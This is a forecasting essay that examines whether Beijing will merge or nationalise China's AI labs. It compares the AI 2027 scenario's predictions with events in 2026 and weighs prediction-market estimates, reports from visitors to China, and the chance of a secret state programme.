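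AI 2027 describes a scenario in which Xi Jinping starts by making China's AI companies share information. At first they exchange only ideas while they finish their own work. By the end of 2026 they share model weights and divide tasks across their data centres, and within about a year the best researchers have joined a single collective led by DeepCent. The state builds them a secure zone with offices and housing at the Tianwan nuclear power station. More than 80 percent of new chips go there, rising to over 90 percent by the end of the year.

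In the scenario, the collective uses only about half of China's compute in 2026. Much of the rest runs recommendation algorithms or sits in small, scattered clusters, and some companies have already promised their new chips to other uses and don't want to give them all up. The scenario calls the process nationalisation, but it describes consolidation and hardly mentions shares in the companies.

The merger in the story also comes before the security crisis. The cause is an argument inside the party that China is losing a race, which is closest to Triolo's condition of an American breakthrough. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of the best American model. Washington responds with cyberattacks on DeepCent, and both sides move forces around Taiwan. By then 40 percent of China's compute is in the zone, cut off from outside networks, and the attacks do little damage. If Kokotajlo's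 team is right, Beijing might centralise to prepare for a crisis, and outsiders who wait for the crisis before looking for signs of centralisation would be too late.

In the same month of the story, advisers talk the American president out of nationalising the leading lab because it would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". Nobody makes this argument to the General Secretary, though Chinese officials could make it just as easily, and it is roughly what Schneider thinks Xi learned from the technology crackdown. The story seems to assume that the country that is behind will centralise first, which is plausible but needs more defence.

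### What happened instead

Kokotajlo's team forecast China's chip supply more accurately than its politics. They expected China to have 3 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026, not far above ChinaTalk's later estimate, though that estimate includes chips abroad. In their story, the labs would by now be sharing weights and running parts of one another's work, but they are still publishing rival models, and new competitors have joined them. That summer Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, described an industry adapting to its shortage of compute through hardware and open models, among other things. DeepSeek, the obvious inspiration for DeepCent, remains a separate business, and Forkast puts its annualised revenue at nearly $500 million.

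A scheme for sharing ideas could exist without outsiders knowing. The rest would be much harder to hide, and it does not fit with DeepSeek's need to raise money for chips.

The merger could also happen later than the scenario predicts. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by the group that wrote the scenario, found that AI was progressing at 58 to 66 percent of the scenario's pace. If events in China slowed by the same proportion, counting from April 2025, the merger would start in the first half of 2027 and finish in late 2028 or early 2029. This estimate is crude because the grading covers only 2025 and a Politburo decision may not be delayed in proportion to AI progress.

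It is hard to tell how likely the scenario's writers thought the Chinese merger was. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that they wrote what they thought most likely on the main points, including government involvement, and then filled in details they knew were improbable. The Tianwan site is clearly one of those details. The merger could be a main point or a detail, because Lifland was not asked about it.

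He also explained why the most likely story is not a list of the most likely events. A dramatic event with a 3 percent chance of happening each month has about a 31 percent chance of happening within a year, but a writer who chose the likeliest event each month would always leave it out. The story includes some of these events, so a reader can't treat one as a prediction for its date. Lifland thinks the team probably included too few.

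The team has a good forecasting record. Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, from August 2021, predicted sweeping controls on AI chip exports more than a year before they began, and Lifland ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard. The team also took comments from more than 100 people and ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out the decisions of governments and companies. These exercises are the closest thing to war games on the subject. The team does not seem to have published how often the players representing China centralised the labs. That count would reflect what the participants expect of Beijing, so it would be useful only if they know Beijing well.

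### An American project as the trigger

Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, spent two weeks in China in late 2024 and described his conversations there in *Why a US AI 'Manhattan Project' could backfire*. He found plenty of skill but little money or political will for a race to AGI. When he asked what might spur the leadership to act, most people said they did not know. One suggestion was that a prominent American state project would do so fastest, especially if it openly aimed at American dominance. Todd concluded that Americans who want to keep their lead should be careful about calling for such a project, and that the US would need much stricter export controls if it went ahead.

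The evidence is thin because it is one suggestion from unnamed people, who had some reason to discourage an American project when talking to a Western visitor. It also predates DeepSeek's R1, and China's leaders have paid far more attention to AI since then. But it fits the theory that states copy the leading power, as do the events of 2026, on a smaller scale. ChinaTalk's article quotes a description of Washington's response to Mythos as a "de facto" licensing regime for frontier models. Such a regime is a form of custody, and Beijing soon discussed one of its own.

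Forecasters have given more attention to an American takeover than to a Chinese one. Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) stood at 20 percent in October 2025, with 82 forecasters and a deadline at the start of 2029. Kalshi, an exchange where people bet real money, has a similar contract that pays out if the US government "takes operational control of any private AI company or project" before 1 January 2030. Its price swings too much to be a precise estimate. According to Octagon AI, it fell from 43 to 34 percent on 16 April 2026 and was back at 43 two days later, with no news found to explain the recovery.

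Neither question requires a Manhattan Project, since an order putting one small start-up under military management would probably resolve both questions as yes. If Metaculus's 20 percent estimate is right, half of such takeovers look to Beijing like a national project, and Beijing responds to half of those with a merger, this route would add about 5 percentage points to the chance of a Chinese merger. Both 50 percent figures are guesses, and nobody has published a forecast of how Beijing would respond.

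### Forecasting questions about China

The most direct forecast is on Manifold, a site where people bet play money. "CCP nationalizes AI Research" is one of five answers to its question *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*. Traders gave it a 13 percent chance in October 2025 and 9 percent in March 2026, with a deadline of 31 December 2026. The question's creator set out terms for several of the other answers but did not define "nationalizes". In the AI 2027 scenario, the process begins with companies sharing information, so a trader could take the word to mean anything from a compulsory research consortium to a state buyout.

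With less than four weeks left and no sign of any of these, the answer will almost certainly be no. That does not prove that 9 percent was too high in March, but long shots on such sites often stay overpriced, because a trader who thinks the real chance of an event is 2 percent earns very little by betting against it at 9 percent.

Manifold's market *CCP AGI‑Pilled by 2027?* has much better terms. It resolves yes if strong public evidence shows by the end of 2026 that at least three of five criteria hold. In December 2025 it stood at 40 percent, with only about ten traders.

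| Criterion | What would meet it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| National goal | A central document sets an AGI goal with a rough date | Not met, because the Five-Year Plan's AGI clause has no date |
| Leaders' statements | Three by Standing Committee members that treat AGI as likely and strategically transformative | No clear examples known |
| National programme | A central AGI body or programme with at least 10 billion yuan or major-project status | None known |
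| Safety rules | An official document with concrete measures tied to AGI-level risks | Arguable, given the September framework |
| Mobilisation | An AGI fund of 100 billion yuan or more, a national computing programme for AGI, or the merger or de facto nationalisation of a leading lab | None known |

The market will probably resolve as no. A merger of the labs would meet only one criterion, and only if official statements gave AGI as its purpose. Beijing could meet three of the others while leaving every lab in private hands. The market measures how seriously the leadership takes AGI in public, so the 40 percent figure is not the chance of a takeover.

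The Manifold market *Will the Chinese government announce a equivalent AI project to Stargate* covered 2025. Stargate is the American data-centre venture led by OpenAI. The market's creator required a public announcement of a single AI project worth at least $50 billion at market exchange rates, and excluded chip factories not built for one such project. Those terms would include an openly announced national programme but not one like the lithography work in Shenzhen, which the government never announced.

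In December 2024, 69 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* gave a 12 percent chance that a nationalised organisation will develop AGI first. The question covers every country, so the chance for China alone must be smaller. It also leaves out a Chinese state programme that reaches AGI second, although that would equally be a takeover of the labs.

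| Question | Probability | Date | Forecasters or traders | Would a secret Chinese merger count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese nationalisation by end of 2026 (Manifold) | 13, then 9 percent | October 2025, March 2026 | About 44, then 61, for all five answers | Only if it became known |
| Leadership convinced about AGI by end of 2026 (Manifold) | 40 percent | December 2025 | About 10 | No |
| First AGI from a nationalised organisation (Metaculus) | 12 percent | December 2024 | 69 | Only if it got there first |
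| American control of an AI company or project before 2029 (Metaculus) | 20 percent | October 2025 | 82 | Not about China |

### Small groups and secret programmes

The four ChinaTalk writers follow China closely, but they are colleagues who had been debating the question, so their forecasts are not independent. A fifth forecast matching Irene Zhang's would raise the average for the secret model from 22.5 to 27 percent, so differences of a few points between these forecasts are not meaningful.

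Secrecy is a larger problem, because a state takeover is Beijing's most extreme option and the one it would try hardest to hide. Public forecasting questions depend on public evidence, so they can at most estimate the probability of a takeover that outsiders find out about. The real probability is higher because it includes takeovers that Beijing could keep secret.

A lack of news is some evidence against a secret model. Suppose a Chinese lab matches Mythos, the chance of a secret model is then 22.5 percent, and such an arrangement would have a 50 percent chance of leaking within a year. A year without a leak would cut the chance of a secret model to about 13 percent. If the chance of a leak were only 20 percent, the chance of a secret model would still be about 19 percent. The Shenzhen lithography project stayed out of the press for years, which suggests that the lower leak rate is possible.

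Censorship might provide an earlier sign. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* (2025) found that one mainstream Chinese outlet covered the scenario but left out the race for superintelligence between China and the United States. The paper does not establish whether a cautious journalist, an editor or an official made that choice, and it warns against reading much into one case. If articles about AGI disappeared from many Chinese outlets at once, that would suggest the leadership had begun treating the subject as a state secret, possibly before anyone noticed that researchers had moved.
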